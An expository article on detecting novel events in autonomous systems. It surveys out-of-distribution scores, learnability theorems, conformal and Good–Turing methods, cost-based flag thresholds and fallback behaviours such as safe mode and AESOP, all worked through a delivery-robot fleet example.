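A robot may be able to tell that a sheep is an animal even if sheep are not on its list of known animals. *Beyond Novelty Detection* (Weinshall, Hermansky and colleagues, 2008) describes a method based on this kind of mismatch. The method runs a general model and a more specific one on the same observation, and labels the observation *incongruent* if the general model gives it a much higher probability than the specific one does. For example, if a model of dogs in general gives a picture a probability of 95%, but models of Afghans, beagles and collies give it a combined 5%, the picture probably shows a breed the system has no model for.

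This method can distinguish a new kind of event from a bad image, which most of the other scores cannot do. If mud covers the lens, the general model also rejects the image, so the event is not incongruent. The method also works for wholes and parts. If the models for head, legs and tail all accept an image but the dog model does not, the parts may be in an unusual arrangement.

One experiment used a speech recognizer whose vocabulary was limited to the 4,968 most frequent words in its training texts. The specific model had to match all speech to those words, while the general model identified only speech sounds. Where their results differed, the speaker had probably used a word outside the vocabulary. At the threshold where the miss and false-alarm rates were equal, both were about 11%. At that false-alarm rate, the fleet would raise about 220 false flags a day.

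The method depends on someone having chosen a general class that covers the new event. "Animal" covers sheep, but the fleet may have no such class for a sinkhole. The method can also label a rare example of a known class as new, for instance if the animal model accepts a dog in a harness but the dog model rejects it.

### Whether the scores measure novelty at all

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. Low confidence means the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and a large distance means the features are unusual. Neither is the same as belonging to a new class, so they think a better formula will not solve the problem.

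Their strongest evidence comes from a simple classifier that they trained, for each network, on the features of both known and novel images. A real system would not have the novel images to train on. Even with this advantage, the classifier made mistakes on the harder novel images. Its AUC was still more than 5 points short of perfect with the largest model they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data.

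Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might find a distinction it missed. But ordinary detectors did much worse than the linear classifier, partly because they give weight to irrelevant features. When the researchers picked the most useful feature directions for a given set of novel images, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. The best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a designer cannot pick them in advance.

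The same objection applies to training several models and flagging the inputs on which they disagree. The models disagree because their training data is too limited to determine a single answer. Adding more examples of dogs and strollers reduces the disagreement, even though the training data still contains no sheep. In an experiment with a related Bayesian method, detection got worse as the training data grew.

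One result that Li and colleagues count as a failure may be what a user wants. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of examples from a different dataset, SNLI, at the usual threshold. But SNLI has the same three possible answers as the training data, so accepting its examples may be correct. Li and colleagues make a similar point about images from a different hospital, which a good system should often handle rather than flag.

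Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, offer a more hopeful view, that some of the failures may come from the features and not from the idea of measuring distance. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, did badly on ImageNet in early tests, but later researchers fixed much of the problem by rescaling the features.

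In the researchers' own tests, no family of scores did best in every case. On convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the novel images resembled the known ones. Distance-like scores became more competitive as the difference grew. On vision transformers, a newer design, the best scores were based on reconstruction and on the part of the features outside their main directions. Which scores did best depended on how tightly each class clustered in feature space, so the researchers could predict a shortlist of good scores from measurements of a network, without any novel examples.

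On a type of network that the predictor had not seen, choosing the best score from the shortlist reduced the average gap to the best available score by 55–80%, compared with always using the best fixed score. An engineer with no novel examples would not know which score on the shortlist was best, but the shortlist would still narrow down what to test. Li and colleagues' objection remains, since the best score available for a network may still be poor.

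### What known examples cannot settle

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm trained only on known examples can learn to detect novel events if those events may follow any distribution. By their definition, an algorithm learns to do this if its error approaches the lowest that its family of classifiers can achieve as the training data grow, whatever novel events it later meets.

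Under mild conditions, learning from known examples alone when to flag an event as novel is also impossible if known and novel events can look the same. Suppose a robot has been trained on dogs but not sheep, and a dog at dusk occasionally appears as a gray, woolly blur. The robot should treat that image as a dog if sheep never produce it, but flag it if sheep produce it very often. The training data are identical in both cases, so more images of dogs would not help the robot decide.

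Even if known and novel events never look the same, detection is not learnable when the possible inputs are unlimited and the family of classifiers has limited capacity. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable in some more restricted settings, such as when the set of possible inputs is finite and the family of classifiers is flexible enough. The theorems therefore rule out a universal detector, but a good detector for sidewalks may still be possible if its designers make correct assumptions about what can turn up there.

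### When the known classes change too

Most tests present known classes in familiar conditions, so only the novel examples look unusual. On the first snowy day of the year, known classes look unusual too. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, simulated this kind of change by applying 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, to both known and novel images. Scores that rely on statistics from the training data fell to an AUC of around 50%, which is no better than chance.

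Lee and colleagues found that a single direction in feature space still separated known from novel images, but that this direction moved as conditions changed. Their method tries to track it by dividing each batch into images that are probably known and probably novel, averaging the features of each group, and using the line between the two averages to score the images. On ImageNet with corruption, this raised the AUC by at least 9 points over earlier methods.

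In the main tests, half the images in every batch were novel, but only about one in 800 of the fleet's events is expected to be new. Nearly 80% of 200-event batches would contain no new events, and the method would then average the features of dogs in odd positions. The method is better suited to a sudden wave of new events, such as the arrival of rental scooters, than to a single flock of sheep.

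Liu and colleagues used sketches, artworks, difficult photographs and newly collected photographs of 314 ImageNet classes as the known examples, and ordinary photographs of the other 686 classes as the novel ones. A detector that reacts to strange appearance will get this backward, because a charcoal sketch of a dog from a known class looks stranger than a clear photograph of an animal outside those classes.

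Their own method breaks an object into parts. A language model lists the parts of each known class, and CLIP checks whether the matching regions of the image look right. A second score measures how closely the arrangement of the parts matches known examples. A bucket may have the outline of a basket, but the surface of its body is wrong. The table compares this method with others on the standard ImageNet test and on the test with changed appearance.

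| Score | Standard test: AUC | Standard test: novel images missed | Changed appearance: AUC | Changed appearance: novel images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.5% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 87.8% |
| Match to known class names | 90.2% | 37.6% | 66.3% | 80.0% |
| Match to known and outside names | 95.7% | 22.3% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| Components | 96.2% | 18.6% | 79.6% | 58.1% |
| Components, with guessed outside names | 97.4% | 11.8% | 80.1% | 55.8% |

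The best detector had an AUC of 80.1% on the harder test and classified 55.8% of the novel images as known. At those rates, the fleet would catch about one new event and raise about 100 false flags a day.

Besides changed appearance, the choice of novel images contributed to the drop. The novel images in the standard test came from other collections, while those in the harder test came from ImageNet itself and were often closer to the known classes. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues helps separate the two effects. It kept the novel images from the standard test but used photographs of 104 known classes from unusual angles and against cluttered backgrounds. The best version of the component method missed only 3.5% of the novel images, while matching to class names missed 40%, up from 23.8% when the known classes looked normal. The worst results seem to come when known classes look strange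 and novel classes look familiar, which is roughly what a robot faces when it meets sheep in the snow.

The component method is also slow. On a server with a powerful graphics card, the full version processed 1.5 images a second, compared with 89 for matching to class names. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the delay to tools they chose to keep the comparison fair. In its current form, a robot could use the method to recheck a suspicious object, but not to check every frame from its camera.

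### New behavior in normal-looking data

The novel events discussed so far looked different to at least one observer. Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, study events that change how a system behaves without shifting the distribution of its data. They use the term "unknown unknowns" only for such events, a much narrower meaning than Dietterich's.

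Suppose a delivery robot steers left as often as right, and a fault reverses its steering. A command to go left now produces a right turn, but the distributions of commands and turns, taken separately, are unchanged. A detector that looks for unusual commands or unusual turns will therefore miss the fault.

Banerjee and Gupta's method looks for a short set of equations that describes how the system's measurements evolve, and then checks whether new data conform to it. In the example, the equation might be

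turn rate = c × steering command

with c positive before the fault and negative after it. The joint distribution of commands and turns does change here. If the distribution of complete sequences stayed exactly the same, no method that relied on those measurements could detect the fault. The phrase "without a distribution shift" therefore has to refer to something less than the full record.

The paper also criticizes how researchers have tested detectors for this kind of data. Under a practice called point adjustment, a detector that flags any moment of a fault gets credit for the whole fault. If a fault lasts 100 time steps, a detector that flags 2% of steps at random has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of them and getting full credit. Many researchers also tuned their thresholds on the test data. With both practices, even untrained methods matched or beat the established ones.

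Without them, existing detectors did much worse on eight new benchmarks that Banerjee and Gupta built for the purpose. Their method beat the alternatives on all eight and on six other datasets. It suits machines whose motion follows compact equations, such as a robot's steering. It is harder to see how the method would apply to a sheep on a sidewalk, because no short equation describes what may appear there.

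### Language models that guess

AI agents built on language models have no fixed list of classes to measure an event's distance from, but they could in principle report in plain words that a case is unfamiliar. Tests of how often they admit that they don't know a fact give a rough indication of whether they would.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The firm behind it, Artificial Analysis, has since removed questions that had become too easy. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate":

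wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined or admitted that it didn't know. It excludes questions the model gets right.

The lowest guessing rate is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Effort is a setting for how long the model reasons. A different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers the most questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

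A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. A model with a high rate can also make relatively few errors if it answers most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. A model with that accuracy and a guessing rate of 50% would answer about 10% of all questions wrong, compared with 35% for a model with 30% accuracy and the same guessing rate.

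Even a perfect rate would be only indirect evidence about new kinds of event, because the test covers recorded facts on topics the model has encountered before. A model that can't recall a date can still recognize that the question calls for one, so the missing date is a known unknown in Dietterich's sense. The question also prompts the model to assess whether it can answer.

An agent at work is often not prompted to check whether an event fits a known class. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices, and a supplier sends a notice that it has sold its unpaid invoices to a bank, which will collect the money from now on. The notice lists amounts, due dates and an account number, much like an invoice. The agent may have all the relevant information about such sales and still pay the notice as an invoice, because nothing prompted it to check whether the document was one.

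## Setting the threshold for a flag

A system needs a threshold to turn a novelty score into a flag. Benchmarks usually use one that accepts 95% of known events, but this convention doesn't account for the cost of flagging a known event or missing a new one. The delivery company has rough figures for both costs, so it can calculate its own threshold.

### What the costs imply

If a robot handles an event as usual, its expected loss from novelty is 500 units times the probability that the event is new. If it stops, it loses 4 units either way. Stopping is cheaper when

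P(new) × 500 > 4, which means P(new) > 0.8%

So a robot should stop even for an event that is 99% likely to be ordinary.

Before the robot looks at an event, the probability that it is new is only about 0.12%. To justify a flag, the observation has to raise that to 0.8%. This requires the observation to be about 6.7 times as probable if the event is new as if it is known, a factor called the *likelihood ratio*. On De Morgan's much lower estimate of the rate of new events, 0.01%, the ratio would have to be about 81.

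Suppose the company can choose between two detector settings. The loose one catches 80% of new events and flags 1% of known ones, while the strict one catches 50% and flags 0.1%. With 2.4 new events among the day's 2,000, the two settings give the following results.

| Policy | Flags per day | Share of flags that are right | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | – | 1,200 |
| Strict detector | 3.2 | 38% | 613 |
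| Loose detector | 21.9 | 9% | 328 |
| Stop for everything | 2,000 | 0.12% | 8,000 |

The loose detector leads to about half as much total loss as the strict one, even though more than nine in ten of its flags are false. It catches 0.72 more new events a day, which prevents 360 units of loss from misreadings, and its 18.7 extra stops add only 75.

Only 9% of flags are correct because known events outnumber new ones by more than 800 to 1. Wrongly flagging even 1% of known events produces ten times as many false flags as correct ones. An operator who looked only at the 9% might tighten the threshold and lose money. Catching a new event saves 496 units, so loosening the threshold saves money as long as each extra catch brings fewer than 124 extra false flags.

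The ranking does not depend much on the 500 units for a misreading, the company's least certain figure. The loose detector stays cheaper than the strict one as long as a misreading costs more than about 104 units. The rate of new events matters more. At De Morgan's rate, the loose detector would cost about 101 units a day, slightly more than never flagging anything, and the strict one would cost 58. The 4 units for a flag leave out the reviewer's time, and if each flag cost more than about 19 units in total, the strict detector would be cheaper.

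The usual benchmark threshold looks poor by this measure. Its 100 or so false flags a day would add 400 units of loss. If the detector also missed 55.8% of new events, as the best one did on the harder image test, the fleet would lose about 1,070 units a day in total, not much less than it would with no detector.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the classic rule for turning costs into a threshold. If an error costs 1 and declining to answer costs c, a classifier should decline when its highest class probability is at most 1 − c. For the fleet, c is 4/500, or 0.008, so a robot should stop unless its highest class probability is above 99.2%.

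The robot does not need an exact probability to apply the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two classes and c = 0.2, knowing that the probability is above 80% is enough, and the decision is the same at 88% and 96%. The cost can also vary with the situation, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If stopping in the middle of a crosswalk costs 50 units, the robot should continue whenever it is more than 90% sure.

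Chow's rule would have stopped the robot that took the sheep for a dog with 97.6% confidence, but partly by luck. If the sheep's raw score for "dog" had been 7 instead of 5, the confidence would have been 99.7%, and the robot would have driven on. The rule treats the highest class probability as the chance of being right, which is true only if the correct class is on the list. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) make this objection to the whole family of classifiers that can decline to answer in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*.

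The rule can also go wrong on known classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and refusals when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A fleet whose classifier is overconfident about dogs but not about strollers could then require higher confidence for dogs.

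Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the rule to new classes. With the fleet's costs, a robot should stop when

r(x) + 496 × [π / (1 − π)] × g(x) > 4

Here π is the probability of a new event before the robot looks, and g(x) is the likelihood ratio. The term r(x) is the expected loss from confusing one known class with another, assuming the event belongs to a known class. If r(x) is zero, the threshold is 6.7, as before. If r(x) is 2 units, because the robot cannot quite tell a dog from a stroller, the threshold falls to 3.4. If r(x) is above 4 units, the robot should stop however familiar the event looks.

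A company that is unwilling to put injuries and late parcels on the same scale can instead set limits, such as accepting at least 70% of known events and at most 20% of new ones, and minimize classification errors within them. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule still adds r(x) to a multiple of g(x), but with a different multiplier and threshold. In a test on synthetic data with those limits, the combined score had an error rate of 13.3% on the known inputs it accepted. The best of three single scores had an error rate of 14.3%, and one of the three could not meet the limits.

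These results assume that g(x) is known, but the fleet has only a novelty score of uncertain quality and a log.

### Guaranteeing a detection rate

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues found a way to set a threshold without labeled examples of new events. Their method uses a clean set of known events, an unlabeled set that mixes known and new events, and α, the share of new events in the mixture. The difference between the scores in the two sets shows how the new events score.

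Suppose 10% of the mixed events are new (α = 10%), and 90% of the clean events and 81.5% of the mixed events fall below a given threshold. Known events in the mixture account for 0.9 × 90% = 81 of the 81.5 percentage points, so the other 0.5 points must come from new events. New events make up 10 points of the mixture, so 5% of them fall below the threshold and the detector catches the other 95%.

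The calculation works with any score, although a bad one will produce many false flags. The trouble is that when new events are rare, it depends on a tiny difference between two large numbers. The paper's theorem gives a log size that guarantees the result:

n > ½ × ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²

Here ε is the allowed shortfall in the detection rate and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With both at 5% and α at 10%, each set needs about 315,000 events. With α at the fleet's 0.12%, each needs about 2.4 billion, or more than 3,000 years of deliveries. The theorem may require more data than necessary, but detection also fell short in the paper's experiments when logs were small and new events were rare. The lowest share of new events in those experiments was 1%.

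The theorem lets the company use an upper bound on α, so it could assume that 10% of events are new and need only 158 days of data. But the scores attributed to new events would then be mostly ordinary ones, and a threshold set to catch 95% of them would flag about 95% of all events.

The guarantee also depends on future new events resembling those in the mixture. If the log contains a few sheep but no scooters, the guarantee applies to sheep and not to scooters.

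### Conformal p-values

Controlling false flags takes much less data. Suppose the engineers set aside 999 known events that they did not use to build the novelty score. When another event arrives, the robot computes

p = (1 + number of the 999 with a score at least as high) / 1,000

If four of the 999 known events score at least as high as the new event, the new event's *conformal p-value* is (4 + 1)/1,000, or 0.005. If the new event is also known and is exchangeable with the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has at most a 1% chance of being in the top ten. A robot that flags events with p ≤ 0.01 will therefore flag at most 1% of known events, on average over possible sets of 999.

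This holds for any score, even a useless one. A detector that assigned scores at random would pass the same test but catch only 1% of new events. The loose detector in the table flags 1% of known events, and 91% of its flags are false, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that an event is 99% likely to be new.

*Conformal prediction* applies the same idea to classes. The system computes a p-value for each known class, which measures how well the event fits that class. It then returns every class whose p-value is above a chosen level α, so the output might be "dog or stroller". If the events are exchangeable and the list of classes is complete, the output includes the correct class at least 1 − α of the time, a property called *coverage*.

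In *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017) concluded that standard conformal prediction could not reliably detect new classes. They held classes out of the training data to test whether a new event would fit no known class and produce an empty answer. In one test, they trained an image network on cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans, then showed it mushrooms. They proposed testing whether an event is known before trying to classify it.

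Average coverage hardly reveals the problem when new events are rare. In the fleet's case, new events can lower a 95% guarantee to 94.88% at worst. If half of all events were new, however, coverage could not exceed 50%, whatever level the designers asked for.

### Conformal Good–Turing classification

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) adds a *joker* to the possible answers, a symbol that stands for every class not yet seen. An answer that includes the joker counts as correct for a new event. The joker would be useless if every answer included it, so the method needs a test for when to leave it out.

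The test assumes that the event is new and looks for evidence against this. If the event is new, its class appears exactly once in the log after the robot adds it. So do the 12 classes that were already singletons. That makes 13 singletons among 10,001 events, and under exchangeability the chance that the last event is one of them is 13/10,001. In general,

p = (M1 + 1) / (n + 1)

where M1 is the number of singletons and n is the size of the log. This is almost the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. A small p-value is evidence that the event is not new, the reverse of the p-values above. Xie and colleagues prove that no valid test can give a smaller one if it uses only the counts of how often classes appear and no randomness.

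This version gives a dog and a sheep the same p-value, so the joker appears in every answer or in none. The feature-based version also considers what the event looks like. Engineers train a model on events whose classes appear at least twice, and the model scores how ordinary each event looks. Then

p = (1 + number of singletons that look at least as ordinary as the event) / (n + 1)

A dog that looks more ordinary than all 12 singletons gets a p-value of 1/10,001, and a sheep that looks stranger than nine of them gets 10/10,001. The p-value is valid even if the model is poor, but with a poor model many answers will include the joker unnecessarily.

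The designers divide the total error they will tolerate, α, among leaving out the correct known class, dropping the joker when the event is new, and errors in a second test. This second test looks for evidence that the event is *not* from a known class, and can reduce the answer to the joker alone. If neither test finds enough evidence, or both do, the answer contains known classes and the joker.

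By the coverage theorem, the answer is correct with probability at least 1 − α if the events are exchangeable. An answer can be wrong in only three ways, each with its own share of the allowed error probability α, and the proof adds up these shares.

The second test has no power unless very rare classes make up much of the log. The fleet has 12 singletons in 10,000 events, so the company should give this test no budget. It can then treat any answer that includes the joker as a flag.

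### Results on synthetic data and faces

In one set of synthetic tests, about a third of events were new and the target coverage was 90%. For classes that appeared in the log once or not at all, the method's coverage was 88–92%. Standard conformal prediction's coverage for those classes was 33–40%, because it can never give a new class as its answer.

Xie and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which each person is a class. They sampled 2,000 people and set the target at 80%.

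| | 2,000 photographs in the log | 6,000 photographs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Test faces that were new | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that were correct | 80% | 80% |
| Known people per answer | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Answers with the joker | 77% | 18% |
| New faces that got the joker | 92% | 55% |

Coverage met the target in both columns, but the share of new faces that got the joker fell from 92% to 55%. The larger log also made the joker right less often, as the share of answers with a joker that were for new faces fell from about 39% to about 15%.

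The researchers compared their method with conformal versions of ordinary open-set classifiers. These classifiers also reached about 80% coverage in most cases, but their answers were much longer. With the small log, a version of OpenMax listed 70 people per answer on average. Its "unknown" class covered everyone missing from the training photographs, including people who appeared only in the calibration photographs.

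For a fleet that needs a flag more than a short list, the simpler score, distance to the nearest training photograph, was probably the better detector with the large log. A classifier based on that distance included "unknown" in 15% of its answers and covered 83% of unseen faces, while the joker appeared in 18% of answers and covered 55%. "Unseen" is slightly broader in the 83% figure because it includes people used only for calibration.

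The experiments used two refinements. The first keeps singletons in the training data, where they help the classifier most, and reweights the calibration data to compensate. The second moves unused error budget to the known classes. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the full guarantee holds only if the budget is fixed in advance. For the version that performed best, their proof holds only as the log grows without limit, and their support for choosing the budget from the data is experimental.

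### Meeting the guarantee without flagging anything

The fleet's p-value for a new event can never exceed 13/10,001, or 0.0013. Suppose the company tolerates 5% error and assigns half of it, 0.025, to new events. Every p-value for a new event is below 0.025, so the test always rules out a new event and the joker never appears. The robots miss every new event, but the guarantee still holds because new events make up only about 0.12% of all events.

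The theorem limits the probability that an event is both new and dismissed, so the system can dismiss every new event and still meet the limit if new events are rare enough. Xie and colleagues note that any budget above the p-value's ceiling is wasted, and their adjustment moves the excess to the known classes. This shortens the answers but doesn't bring back the joker. In their synthetic tests with about 0.6% new events, the joker never appeared and the method covered no new classes. They regard this as the intended behavior when new classes are rare, which is reasonable if all errors are equally bad. For the fleet, though, calling a sheep a dog may be far worse than calling a dog a stroller.

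To get useful flags, the company has to choose a budget below 0.0013. With a budget of 0.0003, the test dismisses an event only if its p-value is at most 3/10,001, so the event must look more ordinary than all but two of the singletons. If the event is new, it is one of 13 singletons in the extended log and is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 13 among them. The chance of a miss is therefore 3 in 13, or 23%. The paper's proof uses the same argument and gives the same figure if no two events have the same score, and ties can only lower it.

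| Budget for new events | Share of new events missed |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.0003 | 3 in 13 |
| 0.0006 | 6 in 13 |
| 0.0013 or more | All |

The robots need the feature-based test here because the simpler one gives every event a p-value of 0.0013. With a budget of 0.0003, the simpler test would make them flag all 2,000 events a day.

The miss rate of 3 in 13 is an average over all the logs the fleet might have collected. Only 12 singletons determine the threshold, so the true miss rate for this log could plausibly be from about 5% to 48%. More data would narrow that range only if it contained more singletons.

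The budget also places no limit on false flags, so the company still needs to compare costs. Lowering the budget by one step, for example from 3/10,001 to 2/10,001, catches another thirteenth of the day's 2.4 new events. That is worth about 92 units, which equals the cost of 23 false flags. The company can run each setting on known events it has set aside, count the flags, and keep lowering the budget as long as each step adds no more than 23 flags a day.

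### When exchangeability fails

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, which fails on the day rental scooters appear. A budget of 0.0003 allows an average of 0.6 missed new events a day, but if that day's 20 scooters look more ordinary than the singletons, perhaps because they resemble parked bicycles, the robots will miss all 20.

Snow causes the opposite error. The conformal threshold flags 1% of known events in the kind of weather in which the engineers collected the 999 examples. If snow pushes 30% of known events past the threshold, the robots will stop about 600 times a day. The resulting loss of 2,400 units is twice the loss from never flagging anything.

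The assumption also fails on a smaller scale with a flock of sheep. Thirty sheep on one street look much alike, so a robot that misses one will probably miss most of them.

In fraud detection, a criminal who can guess roughly what the score measures will design payments to look as ordinary as possible. Each payment then gets the lowest possible p-value, which is the test's strongest evidence for dismissing it, so the filter lets it through.

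Xie and colleagues leave weaker assumptions to future work and suggest reweighting the log when the mix of classes changes. Reweighting would require an estimate of the change, which the company would not have on the scooters' first morning.

Engineers can easily notice some failures by checking the conformal p-values of confirmed known events, which should spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 20 of the day's 2,000 should therefore be at or below 0.01. If 200 are, the engineers need fresh examples and a new threshold. This check would detect the effect of the snow within hours, but it would miss the scooters if the robots had filed them as bicycles, because those events would have raised no flag and nobody would have looked at them.

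## Choosing what the system does before anyone knows what the event is

The loose detector should raise about 22 flags a day across the fleet, and each time the robot has to do something while a reviewer works out what the event is. In the calculations so far, the robot stops, at a loss of 4 units each time. Stopping suits a slow robot on a sidewalk, but an aircraft cannot stop in midair, and even the robot should not stop on a railway crossing.

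According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, engineers who deploy a monitor also need a plan that sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix its cause.

### What a default must satisfy

The system must be able to carry out the default from wherever it is when it flags the event. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 meters per second can stop in little more than a meter. A car at 60 miles per hour needs about 50 meters even if it brakes hard, so it cannot stop before reaching an object that its camera first detects 30 meters away.

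The worst outcome must also be tolerable under every plausible reading of the event. If a robot stops in front of sheep, a fallen branch or a street performer, the likely result is a late parcel, but stopping on a railway crossing could derail a train. Only plausible readings count, because somebody can always invent a story in which stopping on an ordinary sidewalk kills someone.

A good default leaves other actions possible later. A robot that stops can start moving again a minute later. An agent that pays invoices can release a held payment tomorrow, but it may never recover money it sent to the wrong account.

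The system also has to be able to maintain its default action until a reviewer answers. One review takes the fleet's staff 15 minutes, not counting any wait for a free reviewer. A delivery drone with 10 minutes of battery left cannot hover that long, so it needs somewhere to land.

These requirements can conflict. A robot that stops halfway across a crosswalk can easily start again, but it can't stay there for long. It could wait at the far curb for an hour, but to get there it has to move among things it has not identified.

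### The main kinds of default

The usual default for a self-driving car is a *minimal risk condition*, a term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that, despite its name, this condition need not carry the lowest available risk. The term refers only to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and safety is explicitly outside the standard's scope.

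Stopping can even cause a crash. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled its software in 2024 because the cars sometimes braked unexpectedly, for instance when they misjudged a risk ahead. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that a vehicle following closely could then hit the car from behind.

A spacecraft that detects a serious fault usually enters *safe mode*. It switches off nonessential equipment, turns its solar panels toward the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. It can often wait for weeks, because it has power and is unlikely to hit anything. Safe mode is a bad default when the spacecraft has to do something at a fixed time. NASA's New Horizons probe entered it on July 4, 2015, ten days before flying past Pluto, and engineers took about three days to restore normal operation. For the flyby itself, they had programmed the probe to recover from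 a fault and resume its schedule without help from Earth, since a probe in safe mode would have passed Pluto without observing it.

Another approach is to hand control to a simpler program, as in the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, but a monitor switches to a simple, thoroughly verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. Aerospace engineers call this general approach *runtime assurance*.

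For a delivery robot, the simple controller might do nothing but brake. The distance it needs is

v × d + v² / (2a)

where v is the robot's speed, d is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 1.5 meters per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1 meter per second squared, this comes to about 1.3 meters. The monitor therefore switches when anything in the robot's path is about to come closer than that. It does not need to know whether the thing is a dog or a sheep.

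This protects only against dangers the monitor can measure. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, give the example of a drone whose landing zone is covered in burning debris. The drone can burn if it lands there, even if its speed and position stay within limits throughout.

In medicine, the default is often to refer the patient to a specialist. If a program that screens eye photographs for diabetic damage cannot interpret one, the clinic can send the patient to an eye doctor. The patient can usually wait for the appointment because the damage tends to develop slowly. For a suspected stroke, referral is a safe default only if a specialist is available at once, because the patient can't wait.

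A system can also continue at a lower speed or with fewer permissions. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) describes five levels of response to a malfunction. At the mildest level, the car finishes its shift. With a fault in a safety system, it finishes its trip under stricter limits, and with more serious faults it pulls over or stops in its lane. These levels are for problems in the car, so a new kind of event triggers them only if it causes such a problem. A software agent could similarly keep reading and drafting while its permission to send money is suspended.

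### Keeping a fallback within reach

Sinha and colleagues designed AESOP, a method for a drone that needs time to consult a slow but capable model. In their drone experiments, a fast detector turns the camera image into a short text description and compares it with descriptions from earlier, uneventful flights. Each earlier description has a score for how similar it is to the rest, and the detector flags the scene if the new description's similarity score is lower than 95% of those scores. The whole check takes about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer.

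The flag starts a large language model, which decides whether the drone can carry on or should go to one of several *recovery regions*. A recovery region is a place where the drone can safely remain, such as an empty field. But while the language model is working, the drone may fly past the last point from which it could reach the field.

AESOP's planner prevents this by computing, at every time step, the normal route and an escape route to each of a set of recovery regions. All the routes start with the same move, so the drone can make it and still have an escape. The escape routes also stay identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take. After a flag, the drone keeps to this shared stretch, so it can still reach every region when the answer arrives. In practice, the drone slows down while it waits.

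Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone always stays within its limits, such as those on position and speed, and always has at least one escape. They also prove that it takes at most T + 1 steps after the flag to reach the region the language model picks, where T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The proof assumes that an escape exists at the start, that the drone moves as the planner predicts and that the language model never takes longer than K steps. The guarantee offers no protection if the detector misses the event or the language model picks the wrong region.

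In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the region the language model had picked. An earlier planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that looked for an escape only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. These figures don't measure whether that region was the right place to go. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

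The researchers also flew a real drone that was supposed to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, theirs diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding zone. A keyboard on the ground, which was not in the earlier recordings, set off the detector, but the language model correctly chose to land anyway.

The detector is a possible weak point because the escape procedure starts only when the detector flags a scene. In simulated driving, the best version caught 95% of anomalies and wrongly flagged 5% of normal scenes, but it had a correct list of the objects in view. A version that compared images directly caught 86% of anomalies with the same share of false flags. When its recordings came from different routes, this version flagged 57% of normal scenes.

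The language model's delay is another problem. The simulation allowed the model 1.5 seconds, but in timing tests GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average simulated speed of about 2.5 meters per second, the drone would fly 47 meters while waiting for GPT-4. Newer models may be faster, but the proof requires an upper limit on the delay, not an average, and a drone can lose its connection to a model in the cloud. Sinha and colleagues don't specify what the drone should do if no answer arrives in time. A sensible default would be to fly to a region that the designers have picked in advance.

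*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does much of its slow reasoning before an emergency. During normal operation, it uses large models to identify places to retreat to and predict what could go wrong. After an alert, it quickly plans a path to one of those places, avoiding areas it classifies as unsafe. In synthetic tests and on data from a walking robot, it distinguished safe from unsafe situations more accurately than slow models queried only after the alert. It also made simulated and real drones safer.

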